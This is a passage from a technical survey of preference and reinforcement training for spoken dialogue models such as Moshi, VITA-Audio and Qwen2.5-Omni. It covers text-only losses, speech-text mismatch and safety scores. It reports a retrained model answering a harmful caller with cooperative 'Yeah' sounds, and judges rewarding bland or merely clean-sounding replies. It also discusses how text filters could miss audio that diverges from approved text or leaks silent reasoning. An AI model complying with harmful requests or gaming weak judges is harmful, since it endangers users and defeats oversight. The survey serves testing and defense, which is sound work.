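In *Aligning Spoken Dialogue Models from User Interactions*, Wu, Mazaré and colleagues (2025) trained Moshi on preferences about both content and timing. They put a version of Moshi online, let people talk to it about anything, and transcribed the conversations with a timestamp for every word. They then deleted the users' audio to protect privacy.

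Mistral Large 2, a text model, scored each of Moshi's replies on helpfulness, safety, factual accuracy, instruction following and tone, and on whether Moshi interrupted the user or failed to answer. Because language models are unreliable at judging timestamps, the team also used ordinary code to find interruptions and long silences. Each low-scoring reply became the rejected reply in a preference pair.

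The preferred reply in each pair depended on what Moshi had done wrong. If the content was wrong or unsafe, Mistral Large 2 wrote a better reply. If Moshi had interrupted, the team moved the reply to after the user's sentence, and rewrote it only if the content was also poor. If Moshi had stayed silent, Mistral Large 2 supplied an answer. A speech synthesizer then recreated the user's side with its original timing and spoke the new replies in Moshi's voice.

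This produced 154,301 pairs with distinct contexts. The fault was only in the timing in 57% of them, only in the content in 20%, and in both in 23%. Most of the timing-only faults were silences, so the team cut these back, leaving a final set of 93,490 pairs, 73% of which involved content.

### A loss on the text stream

The team used a version of DPO that divides by length, so that long replies do not dominate:

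$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \rho_T(y_w) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \rho_T(y_l)\right)\right]$$

Here $\rho_T(y)$ is the same ratio as in ordinary DPO, but computed over the text tokens only. The codec tokens of both speakers serve as context, but the loss doesn't score them.

Such a loss can teach timing in Moshi, though not in most models, because Moshi's text stream includes padding. Suppose that in the rejected reply Moshi says "What's the route?" while the user is still talking, and in the preferred reply it says the same words a second later. The preferred reply then begins with about 12 more padding tokens, and DPO can make those tokens more likely.

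Wu and colleagues say that including the codec tokens made training unstable in early experiments. They compared four versions of the loss and scored each one from transcripts of Moshi's speech, so the scores reflect spoken words, unlike the 2024 ALERT score. The factual score is an average over three sets of questions. The safety score averages ALERT and XSTest, which checks that a model refuses unsafe requests and answers harmless ones that sound unsafe.

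| Loss | Factual score | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 36.1 | 70.9 |
| DPO on text | 39.2 | 77.8 |
| DPO on text plus a separate DPO loss on codec tokens | 35.3 | 69.9 |
| One DPO loss on text and codec tokens together | 35.5 | 69.7 |
| DPO on text plus ordinary next-token training on codec tokens | 34.3 | 78.3 |

Adding codec tokens to the preference loss removed all the gains. Wu and colleagues suggest that the preferred replies had better content and timing but not necessarily better sound, so the model had nothing useful to learn from their codec tokens.

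Training that scored only text made the spoken answers safer, at least judging by the transcript. For example, when asked how to break into a house, the original model offered tips, while the trained model declined and invited another question.

It is less clear that preferences about safety caused the improvement. The team also trained on each type of pair separately:

| Pairs used | Number | Factual score | Safety score | Words before a long pause |
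|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 36.1 | 70.9 | 20.8 |
| Content faults only | 30,045 | 36.7 | 67.7 | 26.5 |
| Interruptions only | 16,177 | 37.2 | 70.1 | 26.1 |
| Silences only | 72,223 | 39.4 | 77.2 | 88.5 |
| All distinct contexts | 154,301 | 39.8 | 77.8 | 81.2 |
| Final set | 93,490 | 39.2 | 77.8 | 51.4 |

Pairs about content alone lowered the safety score, but pairs that taught Moshi to answer instead of staying silent raised it by 6.3 points. One possible reason is that a model that says little gets no credit for refusals it doesn't speak. The answers that Mistral Large 2 wrote to replace silences may also have included refusals.

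The last column counts the words Moshi says before it pauses for 20 padding tokens, or 1.6 seconds. Training on silences quadrupled that count, to roughly half a minute of talk. The final set was a compromise between scoring well and letting the user speak, but the team still adjusted the amount of padding again when it deployed the model.

Human raters compared the original and trained models on 99 conversations each. In conversations of about 30 seconds, they preferred the trained model for coherence, engagement and relevance. In longer ones, they still found it more engaging, but the other results were mixed. The raters read transcripts, so they did not judge the audio.

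### What happened to the audio

In Moshi's equations, the probability of a text token depends only on the Temporal Transformer and one linear layer, so a loss on text tokens doesn't update the Depth Transformer's weights. It changes only the Depth Transformer's input, as with the decoders of LLaMA-Omni 2 and MiniMind-O, but for Moshi there are measurements.

Wu and colleagues compared the text stream with a transcript of the speech, before and after training. They did this for the Moshi voice used in the original conversations and for a second version of the model with a different female voice.

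| Model | Word error rate before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Voice used in the training pairs | 5.70% | 4.89% |
| Different voice | 3.78% | 5.88% |

After training, speech followed the text slightly more closely in the version with the matching voice, but mismatches between speech and text rose by more than half in the version with the other voice. Both versions excluded codec tokens from the loss, but the model still received them as context, which was in the wrong voice for the second version. Wu and colleagues think this difference in voice caused the decline. The second version's safety score rose from 66.2 to 77.2, so its spoken answers became safer even as its speech became less accurate.

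The changes are small and reported without a margin of error. About one word in 20 differs in every case, and the rates don't separate refusals from ordinary replies. Nobody has reported a case in which Moshi's text refused and its voice complied, but these figures are too coarse to rule one out.

The team also noticed by ear that, after training on content faults alone, Moshi coped less well with silence from the user and occasionally made noises. Wu and colleagues cite noises during silences as a reason not to choose a model by its scores alone. A word error rate would miss them unless the recognizer transcribed a noise as a word. During a silence the text stream holds only padding, so the decoder depends on $z_s$, which the training had altered.

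### Silence and overlap

*A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) classifies moments in a conversation by timing, from clean handovers through overlapping speech to silence on both sides, and treats the speaker's intent as a separate dimension. The same words can occur in any timing category in which someone speaks.

In an example from *Instruct-FD* (2026), Moshi was instructed to wait until the user had completely finished. The user said that something was on their mind and stopped at 2.40 seconds. Moshi began "What's that" at 2.56 seconds, the user carried on at 2.64, and the two talked over each other for about half a second. The fault shows only when the timing of Moshi's words is compared with the user's speech, so anyone reading Moshi's words alone would approve them. PersonaPlex, an NVIDIA model that extends Moshi's design with written role instructions and a choice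 of voice, waited as instructed.

Silence is even harder to judge from a transcript of Moshi's words. It is a serious failure after the user asks "Should I call an ambulance?" but correct while the user is mid-sentence, and the transcript looks the same in both cases. A reviewer of a full-duplex model therefore has to approve a timeline, including the padding, and the right timeline depends on what the user does next.

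### Reinforcement learning on timing

Ohashi, Zeghidour and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Faceted Interactivity Alignment in Full-Duplex Speech Models*, trained Moshi and PersonaPlex on four such behaviors. They cut short clips from recordings of people talking, had the model respond to one speaker's side several times, and rewarded the better responses. Kyutai's *Multi-Faceted Interactivity Alignment in Full-Duplex Speech Models*, the model card for the released versions, gives a limit of 2,000 clips per behavior. The rewards were as follows:

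- While the user pauses mid-thought, the model earns the reward only by staying silent.
- When the user finishes, a shorter delay before the reply earns more.
- While the user tells a long story, the model earns more for backchannels (brief sounds such as "mm-hm") at the moments when the human listener made them, and less for taking over.
- When the user interrupts, a shorter delay before answering the interruption earns more.

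Rewarding speed alone encourages quick but irrelevant replies, so for replies and interruptions the team added a quality score. Qwen3-235B-A22B read transcripts of both speakers and rated the reply for relevance and naturalness on a three-point scale. The team standardized the speed and quality scores separately before adding them. Suppose four replies have delays of 0.2, 0.2, 1.0 and 1.0 seconds and quality scores of 3, 1, 3 and 1. Their standardized speed scores are 1, 1, −1 and −1, their standardized quality scores are 1, −1, 1 and −1, and their totals are 2, 0, 0 and −2. Training therefore makes the quick, relevant reply more likely and the slow, irrelevant one less likely, while the quick, irrelevant one gets no boost.

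The rewards came from the audio, but the training changed only the probabilities of text tokens, as in the work of Wu and colleagues. If the text is fine but the decoder garbles it, the quality score drops and the training penalizes the text tokens. Over many samples, this can steer the model away from text it tends to speak badly, but it does not train the decoder to speak that text better.

These are the results for the versions trained on Seamless Interaction, a collection of conversations between actors and between members of the public:

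| Measure | Moshi before | Moshi after | PersonaPlex before | PersonaPlex after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes over during a pause (synthetic clips) | 44.5% | 30.7% | 48.2% | 35.0% |
| Takes over when it should only acknowledge | 25.5% | 14.5% | 18.2% | 7.3% |
| Replies when the user finishes | 73.9% | 95.8% | 95.8% | 97.5% |
| Delay after an interruption | 1.38 s | 0.41 s | 0.27 s | 0.22 s |
| Relevance after an interruption (0 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.50 | 4.53 |

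Both models became quicker to answer and better at keeping quiet, even though the two goals conflict. In a version of Moshi trained on other data without the quality score, relevance fell to 3.05, below the untrained model's 3.44, so the quality reward mattered. Sound quality, as scored by an automatic predictor, changed little. Ohashi and colleagues don't report how closely the speech matched the text after training.

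Others protect the content by separating it from the timing. Hsiao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *ASPIRin*, group the text vocabulary into two options, speaking and silence, and apply reinforcement learning to that choice. If padding, the silence option, has a probability of 0.6, training can raise the other 0.4 as a whole without favoring any particular word. Relevance still fell slightly in their tests, from 3.89 to 3.73. *Decoupling Conversational Dynamics in Full-Duplex Spoken Models through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the usual loss of quality to training "what to say" and "when to speak" together. It reports better timing with no loss in reasoning or factual answers.

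Conversations with several people remain difficult. *Duplex-MPE* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open systems, including PersonaPlex and the retrained Moshi, on when to answer, stay silent or stop. Some systems spoke often but answered inaccurately or failed to keep quiet. A text model working from transcripts responded far more often to explicit requests than to implied ones, while the speech systems showed no significant difference between the two.

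Training on timing can also weaken safety. Ohashi and colleagues trained a second pair of models on Fisher, a collection of telephone calls between strangers. In a test where an automated caller pressed for harmful help, PersonaPlex's safety score fell from 3.26 to 3.00 after training on Fisher, but was 3.28 after training on Seamless Interaction. In the example they give, the original PersonaPlex had already failed to refuse, and the retrained one answered with short, cooperative sounds such as "Yeah". Ohashi and colleagues attribute this to the friendly style of the calls. The quality score didn't prevent it because it rated relevance and naturalness, and a friendly "Yeah" can score well on both.

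The meaning of "yeah" also depends on its timing. In the middle of the caller's sentence, it signals that the model is listening, but half a second after the caller asks "So you'll help me?", it signals consent. The text stream holds the same token in both cases, so a content filter without access to the caller's side of the conversation can't distinguish them.

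## Step-Audio-AQAA and WavAlign: preference losses on text tokens alone

Wu and colleagues got better results from Moshi when they left the codec tokens out of their preference loss. StepFun did the same for a much larger model, Step-Audio-AQAA, in June 2025, and WavAlign tested the approach on two more models in April 2026. In these models, one network produces both text and codec tokens, so researchers can run the same training with the loss on all tokens or on text tokens alone and compare the results.

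### Text and codec tokens in one network

*Step-Audio-AQAA* (StepFun's Step-Audio Team, 2025) adds 5,120 codec tokens to the vocabulary of a language model with 130 billion parameters. The model alternates 10 text tokens with 15 codec tokens in a single sequence, then writes only codec tokens once the text ends. A second of speech takes about 42 codec tokens, so 15 of them last 0.36 seconds. All five text tokens of "Do not mix them." would come before the first sound. Even a 100-token answer would be complete in text after little more than three seconds of speech, which gives a text filter far more warning than Moshi does.

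The speech seems to depend on that text. With GPT-4o as judge, a version that produced only codec tokens scored 1.72 for chat quality, against 4.03 for the version with the 10:15 pattern. That makes it less likely that the network could produce coherent speech that gives a different answer from its text. The team says the text has to cover the speech that follows it, but this can't fully explain the results, because a 3:5 pattern supplies nearly as much text per second and scored only 1.03.

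*VITA-Audio* (Long, Shen and colleagues, 2025) also alternates text and codec tokens. In its slowest mode, the main model produces every token. In faster modes, small add-on modules predict codec tokens from the main model's last hidden state and the token it has just chosen. When the researchers hid every text position except the current word's, the model still pronounced that word correctly, even when it contained a Chinese character with two readings. When they hid all the text, the model babbled. So the speech depended mainly on the hidden state at the current word, which held enough context to determine the pronunciation. The researchers support this with examples but give no counts.

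Kimi-Audio generates text and speech in parallel. According to Kimi Team's *Kimi-Audio Technical Report* (2025), both share the lower layers, and the network then splits into one stack of layers for text and another for codec tokens.

### The masked loss

The Step-Audio Team first applied DPO to every token of the reply. The text and audio then sometimes did not match, and the team suspected that DPO had damaged the model's ability to generate speech. The team gives no error rates or examples, so the mismatches could range from slurred words to a different answer.

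The team then masked the codec tokens, which means leaving them out of the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \sum_t m^w_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a^w_t \mid s^w_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^w_t \mid s^w_t)} - \beta \sum_t m^l_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a^l_t \mid s^l_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^l_t \mid s^l_t)}\right)\right]$$

The superscripts $w$ and $l$ mark the preferred and the rejected reply. The token at position $t$ is $a_t$, and $s_t$ is everything before it, including earlier codec tokens. The mask $m_t$ is 1 for a text token and 0 for a codec token. Each logarithm is the log-ratio for one token, which is positive if training has made that token more likely. The sums, $\beta$ and $\sigma$ work as in ordinary DPO. This loss does not divide by length, unlike the one Wu and colleagues used for Moshi.

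The unmasked version is likely to produce mismatches, for a reason the team does not mention. Suppose the text of a rejected reply is "Yes, you can mix them" and the recording reads it accurately. DPO makes each token of that reply less likely, given the tokens before it. The developers want this for the text tokens. But the codec tokens come after text that already contains "Yes", so making them less likely teaches the model to read that text less accurately.

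The released model is poor evidence about what masked DPO achieved, because StepFun averaged three sets of weights to make it. Two came from successive stages of supervised fine-tuning, $W_1$ and $W_2$, and one from DPO. Since DPO started from $W_1$, its weights can be written as $W_1 + d$, where $d$ is the change it made. The average is then

$$\frac{5W_1 + 5W_2 + (W_1 + d)}{11} = \frac{6W_1 + 5W_2 + d}{11}$$

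so only an eleventh of that change survives. Human raters compared the merged model with Kimi-Audio and Qwen-Omni on nine skills, such as role-play and singing. Refusing dangerous requests was not one of them.

### How codec tokens can drown out a content preference

Take one preference pair, with $\beta = 0.1$, and add up the log-ratios separately for text and codec tokens:

| | Text | Codec | Total |
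|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred reply | +0.4 | −1.0 | −0.6 |
| Rejected reply | −0.6 | +0.8 | +0.2 |
| Margin (preferred minus rejected) | +1.0 | −1.8 | −0.8 |

The model has already moved toward the preferred reply on the text tokens, so the masked loss is $-\log \sigma(0.1 \times 1.0) = 0.644$, below the starting value of 0.693. With all tokens included, the margin is negative and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0.1 \times -0.8) = 0.734$, as if the model had learned to prefer the rejected reply.

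Training can then lower the all-token loss without improving the text. If the codec margin rose from −1.8 to +1.8 while the text margin fell from +1.0 to zero, the total margin would be +1.8 and the loss 0.607. The model would have improved by that measure despite losing everything it had learned about content.

Speech has so many tokens that even random variation can cause this. At an ordinary pace, a 40-word reply takes about 16 seconds, which is about 53 text tokens and 667 codec tokens in Step-Audio-AQAA. Suppose the log-ratio of each codec token varies independently around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05. The difference between the summed codec log-ratios of two such replies then has a standard deviation of $0.05 \times \sqrt{2 \times 667} \approx 1.8$. With a text margin of +1.0, the total margin would be negative in about 29% of pairs, even though the codec tokens contain no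 preference.

### Results on VITA-Audio and Kimi-Audio

Chen and colleagues trained VITA-Audio with DPO and with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a close relative of the GSPO method used for Qwen3-Omni. They applied each method either to all tokens or to text tokens alone, a comparison that StepFun left out. For Kimi-Audio, they report only the all-token versions and their hybrid method.

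The content score below averages results on five question sets that test knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. The refusal score comes from AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. Both scores depend only on the written output. Gemini-2.5-Pro assigns the expressiveness score from the audio.

| Training | VITA content | VITA refusals | VITA expressiveness | Kimi content | Kimi refusals | Kimi expressiveness |
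|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0 | 94.1 | 2.55 | 69.1 | 100 | 2.56 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 50.7 | 99.2 | 2.59 | 64.9 | 100 | 2.71 |
| DPO, all tokens | 35.1 | 65.0 | 1.22 | 61.8 | 88.5 | 1.70 |
| DPO, text only | 54.4 | 71.3 | 2.56 | – | – | – |
| GRPO, all tokens | 55.4 | 96.3 | 2.43 | 69.2 | 100 | 2.65 |
| GRPO, text only | 56.2 | 96.3 | 2.56 | – | – | – |
| Hybrid | 57.6 | 97.1 | 2.91 | 70.8 | 99.5 | 2.90 |

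With DPO, including the codec tokens halved VITA-Audio's expressiveness score and cut its content score by 20 points, so in a shared network a bad loss on speech can also harm the text. With GRPO, the scores with and without codec tokens differ by about a point on content and 0.13 on expressiveness, which could be chance.

Text-only DPO avoided most of that damage, but it did not improve content on average, and the refusal score fell from 94.1 to 71.3. Moshi's safety score had gone up after the same kind of training. The most likely reason for the difference is that only 74 of the 13,510 training samples come from sets labeled as being about safety, and the judge that ranked the replies scored the quality of the answer and the voice. Masking the codec tokens protects speech from unhelpful updates, but it can't make the preferences favor refusals. The refusal score covers only text, so it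 doesn't show whether the audio also contained a refusal whenever the text did.

The DPO pairs also depended on how the replies sounded. For each prompt, Chen and colleagues generated eight spoken replies, had a judge score content and sound from 1 to 5, and averaged the two scores. The replies with the highest and lowest averages became the pair if those averages were at least 0.5 apart. A reply with 3 for content and 5 for sound would therefore beat one with 4 and 3, and a text-only loss would train the model toward the worse text. This probably didn't happen often, since human ratings of VITA-Audio's replies varied nearly three times as much in content as in sound. Still, it may have made text-only DPO less effective.

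A later experiment better isolates the effect of token choice. It trained VITA-Audio on an equal mixture of supervised fine-tuning and GRPO, changing only which tokens the GRPO loss covered. The model trained with the GRPO loss on text tokens alone averaged 52.6 on four tests of reasoning and instruction following, compared with 48.7 for the model trained with it on all tokens. Their expressiveness scores were 2.60 and 2.48, respectively.

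### Weak rewards and noisy gradients

Part of the problem is that automatic judges rate sound poorly. Chen and colleagues had people and automatic judges rate several replies to the same prompt, then measured how well the two orders agreed, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For Gemini-2.5-Pro, which supplied the rewards, agreement was 0.50 for content and 0.15 for sound on VITA-Audio's replies, and 0.58 and 0.29 on Kimi-Audio's. A loss on codec tokens therefore trains the model on rankings that people would often disagree with.

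The team also compared the gradients from the text tokens and the codec tokens. A gradient gives the direction and size of the change that a loss makes to each weight. Under preference training, the text gradient was much larger, and the two were nearly perpendicular on average, with wide variation between steps.

These measurements don't contradict the arithmetic above, where the codec tokens overwhelmed the text, because they concern the size of the weight changes rather than the score that DPO gives to a pair. A codec gradient can be small at each step and still do harm. Most codec tokens had little to do with why a reply was better, yet they share the credit for it. Chen and colleagues argue that the resulting updates are close to random and, over many steps, add up to unstable rhythm and timbre.

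### The hybrid recipe

Since the codec tokens need some training signal to keep the speech stable, Chen and colleagues combine two losses. Supervised fine-tuning covers all tokens, and GRPO covers the text:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1 - \lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}}^{\text{text}}, \qquad \lambda = 0.8 \times \sigma\big(k(r_{\max} - 3)\big) \times \frac{\mathrm{Var}(r)}{4}$$

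At each step, the model gives four spoken replies to a prompt, and Gemini-2.5-Pro scores the audio from 1 to 5. The weight $\lambda$ is high only if the best score, $r_{\max}$, is good and the scores differ widely. The constant $k$ sets how sharply $\lambda$ rises as the best score passes 3. Scores of 5, 5, 1 and 1 have a variance of 4, so $\lambda$ approaches 0.8 if $k$ is large. Scores of 3, 3, 3 and 2 give a $\lambda$ of about 0.02, so the step is almost entirely supervised. The software also smooths $\lambda$ over time, keeping 90% of its previous value at each step. Without the smoothing, expressiveness fell from 2.92 to 2.53.

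During training, $\lambda$ started between 0.1 and 0.2 and settled between 0.35 and 0.55. The finished model had the best average scores for content and expressiveness on both systems. In a blind comparison of 80 pairs of replies, raters preferred the finished model in 69% and the original VITA-Audio in 18%. None of these tests compares the spoken words with the text, so the recipe's effect on text-speech consistency is unknown.

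### Where a text-only loss reaches

As in Mini-Omni, a loss on the text also moves the shared weights that produce the codec tokens. A small training step of size $\eta$ on the text gradient $g_T$ changes the codec loss by about

$$-\eta\, g_T \cdot g_S = -\eta\, \lVert g_T \rVert\, \lVert g_S \rVert \cos\alpha$$

where $g_S$ is the codec gradient and $\alpha$ the angle between the two. If they are perpendicular, the cosine is zero and the speech is unaffected to a first approximation. The measurements on VITA-Audio put the average near zero, which fits the finding that text-only GRPO left expressiveness at 2.56, against 2.55 before. But the wide variation means that single steps can still push the speech either way, with nothing in the loss to correct them.

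With a separate Talker, whose weights are $\phi$, the Thinker computes the probability of the text without using $\phi$ at all. So $\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} / \partial \phi = 0$, and only the Talker's input can change, as with the decoder of LLaMA-Omni 2:

| Model | Weights that produce speech | Input for a fixed prompt and sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Step-Audio-AQAA | Change throughout | Not separate |
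| VITA-Audio, slowest mode | Change throughout | Not separate |
| Kimi-Audio | Shared layers change, codec layers do not | Changes |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | Do not change | Changes, through the hidden states |
| Qwen3-Omni | Do not change | Text part stays the same if the embeddings do; features of the user's audio can change |

*Duopra* (2026) measures this change of input. Its Talker, like that of Qwen2.5-Omni, receives the embedding of each token plus a processed version of the Thinker's hidden state. The average cosine similarity between the Talker's new and original inputs, where 1 means the same direction, was 0.935 after supervised fine-tuning of the Thinker and 0.929 after reinforcement learning. Both correspond to angles of about 21 degrees. The hidden-state part may have turned further, because the token embedding is the same in both inputs. Retraining only the small projector that processes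 the hidden state raised the similarity to 0.974, or 13 degrees.

Outside developers may create the same problem when they adapt a released model. *Thinking-while-speaking* (2026), for example, describes supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning focused on the Thinker of a small Qwen2.5-Omni. If the Talker stays unchanged, it receives hidden states it was not trained on. *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026) avoids this by training its Talker without the Thinker, on transcripts in the Thinker's output format. The design also aims to keep the Talker from learning to vocalize without text.

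However, the speech loss can change the Thinker if developers train both modules together, the Talker reads the Thinker's hidden states, and nothing blocks the gradients. *Hello-Chat* (2026) describes this kind of joint training, with a text loss for the Thinker and a speech loss for the Talker. In such a model, training meant to improve the voice could weaken a refusal. Long and colleagues blocked these gradients when they first trained VITA-Audio's add-on modules.

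Some of the findings from shared networks therefore apply to Thinker-Talker models. The weakness of automatic judges applies because it doesn't depend on the architecture. The arithmetic also applies if the Talker's and Thinker's log-ratios are combined by addition in a single preference score. However, training a Talker on its own can't damage the Thinker's writing the way all-token DPO damaged VITA-Audio's, because the Talker's loss doesn't update the Thinker. The supervised half of the hybrid recipe, which keeps a shared network's speech stable, is also unnecessary for a Talker whose weights and inputs stay fixed. A Talker that takes the Thinker's hidden states as input may need something comparable, such as Duopra's retrained projector.

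### Separate pairs for meaning, sound and emotion

Leaving codec tokens out of every preference loss means giving up on preferences about the voice. Arora, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems with Reinforcement Learning*, kept them by building different pairs for different qualities. Their model writes a text reply $y$ and then speaks it as audio $a$, so the log-probability of the whole reply splits approximately in two:

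$$\log \pi(a, y \mid x) \approx \log \pi(y \mid x) + \log \pi(a \mid x, y)$$

Pairs about meaning use only the first term of the loss, which leaves out the audio. For these pairs, a text model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, scores several candidate texts. Pairs about sound use only the second term, and both recordings in a pair contain the same text. One set ranks recordings by predicted sound quality, another by word error rate against the text, and a third by how closely their emotion resembles the original speaker's at that point in the phone call. The four sets contain 165,700 pairs in total.

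This avoids the flaw in all-token DPO, since no pair penalizes an accurate reading of a bad answer. Codec tokens also helped here, though they had hurt Moshi, because the recordings in a pair differ in exactly the quality that those tokens control. When training for meaning, Arora and colleagues also tried a joint loss on text and speech, but the text-only loss gave the strongest and most stable gains.

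| Training | Meaning (0–10) | Sound quality | Word error rate | Emotion rank (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.18 | 2.16 | 6.1% | 2.29 |
| Pairs for that quality only | 6.33 | 3.06 | 3.3% | 1.98 |
| Meaning, sound quality and word accuracy | 6.29 | 2.85 | 1.0% | – |
| All four | 6.33 | 2.85 | 1.7% | 3.00 |

The fall in word error rate matters most for unapproved speech, because the model was replying to real conversations rather than reading supplied sentences. However, the figures overstate the model's accuracy, because the same recognizer, Whisper, is used to both select and score the recordings. For every reply, the system makes ten recordings, transcribes them with Whisper and keeps the one closest to the text. Whisper then transcribes the chosen recording for the final score. The phone calls also contain few occasions to refuse anything, and none of the rewards concerns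 safety.

When Arora and colleagues trained on everything together, emotion fell below the untrained model's level. They suspect that the judge of meaning favors bland replies, such as "Yeah, I know, I know," which leave little emotion to express.

Other researchers combine the scores for different qualities into one reward. *EchoChat* (2026), which describes a model for empathetic conversation, adds a content score from 0 to 5 to a score of 1 or 0 for whether the emotion in the voice suits the user. If the content score is divided by 5 and the two are weighted equally, a reply that scores 5 for content in the wrong tone gets 0.5, while one that scores 2 in the right tone gets 0.7. A warm voice could make up for a worse answer, or for a harmful one if the content score doesn't penalize harm. The judge may also reward something irrelevant. *SDiaReward* (2026) warns that a reward model can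 learn to prefer clean studio recordings to noisy ones even when the conversation in them is worse.

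## SHANKS and think-aloud models: reasoning that is not meant to be spoken

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and the user sees only the answer. In a voice model, the Talker should leave this reasoning unsaid, so it provides a natural test of whether speech stays within the approved words. In the earlier refusal example, the Thinker's hidden state contained little more of the dangerous answer than a 0.25 probability of "Sure", because the Thinker never wrote the rest. A Thinker that reasons first may write out the whole answer and then refuse to give it. It has then computed a hidden state for every word of that answer, and a tester knows which words to search for in the audio.

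Silent text can also come from software tools. *Duopra* describes a Thinker that writes its tool calls in a private part of its output and reads the results before it speaks. If a result includes a customer's address and the answer omits it, the audio should omit it too.

### Thinking while the user talks

*SHANKS* (Chiang, Wang and colleagues, October 2025) taught Qwen2.5-Omni to reason while it listens. The software cuts the user's speech into four-second chunks. While the user speaks one chunk, the Thinker reasons silently about everything before it, using up to about 320 tokens. When the user finishes, the Thinker reasons once more and writes its reply.

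The team tested this on two tasks. In the tutoring task, a synthetic voice states a math problem and works through a solution, and the model should interrupt if it hears a mistake. The task included 1,140 wrong solutions and 1,280 correct ones, and the recordings averaged 49 seconds. The comparison model decided whether to interrupt without reasoning.

| Model | Interrupts wrong solutions | Share of those interruptions that are valid | Interrupts correct solutions |
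|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 13.8% | 26.8% | 1.4% |
| SHANKS | 84.8% | 63.9% | 30.6% |

Reasoning made the model far better at catching mistakes, but it also interrupted almost a third of the correct solutions.

In the other task, the user asks for travel arrangements that need about five calls to booking tools. SHANKS completed 56.9% of the required calls while the user was still speaking, but it made all the calls correctly for only 35.2% of requests, mainly because it seldom retried a failed call. A model that waited for the user to finish succeeded on 63.2%. Combining the two methods brought the success rate to 62.3% and cut the number of tokens generated between the end of the request and the reply from 313 to 117.

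The tutoring task could also test whether silent reasoning leaks into speech. In one example from the paper, the Thinker silently works out the final answer before the student starts on a solution. If the written interruption corrected one step but the audio also spoiled the exercise by giving the final answer, which the student had not reached, the most likely source would be the silent reasoning.

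### What the Talker receives

By default, Qwen2.5-Omni's Talker receives each token the Thinker writes, along with the token's hidden state, and speaks all of the text, including any reasoning. Xie and colleagues report that a small Qwen2.5-Omni took tens of seconds to reach its answer when it reasoned aloud. Chiang and colleagues fine-tuned the Thinker to put its reasoning between an opening and a closing marker, and their software passes only the reply's tokens and their hidden states to the Talker.

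This depends on the Thinker using the markers correctly. If it marks the end of its reasoning too early, the Talker will read the rest of the reasoning aloud. A text filter could catch this, because the words would be in the text sent to the Talker. *Thinking-while-speaking* gives a mild example of reasoning in the text meant for speech. Before the training data was refined, one answer included "The equation is 12 + x = 35" without explaining what x was.

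The software also has to remove reasoning from the prompt. Qwen2.5-Omni's released code gives the Talker a vector for every position before the answer, and in SHANKS those positions include the earlier chunks of reasoning. A developer who filtered only the newly written text could therefore pass the old reasoning to the Talker word for word. Under a literal reading of the SHANKS description, this can't happen because the Talker receives only the reply. But then the Talker also doesn't receive the user's question, which it had during its original training.

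For the tutoring task, the team fine-tuned the Thinker on just under 5,000 examples and does not mention training the Talker. For the travel task, it reports also tuning the output layer and token embeddings "of the talker model" so that the model could use the new markers. This may be a slip for "thinker", since the Thinker writes those markers. Training the Talker would also have been difficult because the tokenizer that turns recordings into Qwen2.5-Omni's codec tokens is not public (Chiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *STITCH*).

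### How reasoning gets into the answer's hidden states

In each layer of the Thinker, attention gathers information from earlier positions. A single attention head (one of several that work in parallel) computes

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j, \qquad \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} = 1$$

where $v_j$ is a vector computed at position $j$, and $\alpha_{ij}$ is the weight that position $i$ gives it. The sum covers everything the Thinker has read or written so far, including the silent reasoning.

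Suppose a user asks about cleaning a bath with bleach and ammonia. The Thinker generates the reasoning, "Together they release chloramine. A short warning is enough," and then the reply, "Do not mix them."

1. The Thinker computes vectors for every word of the reasoning, including "chloramine".
2. At the position of "Do", one head gives "chloramine" a weight of 0.2. Its output is $0.2\,v_{\text{chloramine}}$ plus a mixture of other vectors with a total weight of 0.8.
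3. The layer adds a transformed version of this output to its vector for "Do". Later layers process the result, and the same thing can happen at "not", "mix" and "them".
4. The software deletes the reasoning tokens and their hidden states, and passes the answer's tokens and hidden states to the Talker.

Deleting the reasoning removes the word "chloramine" from the Talker's input, but the hidden state for "Do" still contains information from that word. To remove that too, a developer could rerun the Thinker on the question and the finished answer, without the reasoning. This would take extra computation, and the new states might be unlike those the Thinker normally produces after reasoning.

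Silent reasoning also changes the earlier algebra. Without it, the prompt $x$ and the text $y$ fully determined the hidden states. Now $h = f(x, r, y)$, where $r$ is the reasoning, and random sampling can produce different reasoning before the same answer. The audio $a$ can therefore depend on something that neither the prompt nor the answer determines. If the Talker has no other access to the reasoning,

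$$0 \le I(a; r \mid x, y) \le I(h; r \mid x, y)$$

If the Thinker can reach "Do not mix them." through two equally likely lines of reasoning, and the hidden states differ between them, those states can give the speech decoder at most one bit of information about which line was used. A tester of SHANKS therefore has to vary the reasoning as well as the prompt and the answer.

This doesn't mean that the Talker can recover "chloramine" from the state for "Do", or that its training encourages it to. But reasoning is useful only if it affects the answer, so some of it must reach the states from which the Thinker writes that answer. The STITCH experiments support this. When Chiang and colleagues replaced the model's silent reasoning with text from other models, reasoning from stronger models generally made the written answers more accurate, and reasoning from a one-billion-parameter Llama model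 made them less accurate.

STITCH uses a single network that alternates between silent reasoning, answer text and codec tokens. Its codec tokens can attend to the reasoning directly, so there is no separate Talker whose input a developer could filter. The team transcribed the audio, including that of a comparison model that could run with or without reasoning. On math questions, that model's transcripts scored 2.9 percentage points below its written answers without reasoning and 4.1 points below with it. These gaps are weak evidence about leaks, because a correct answer leaked from the reasoning would tend to raise the transcript's score.

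### When only the Thinker is retrained

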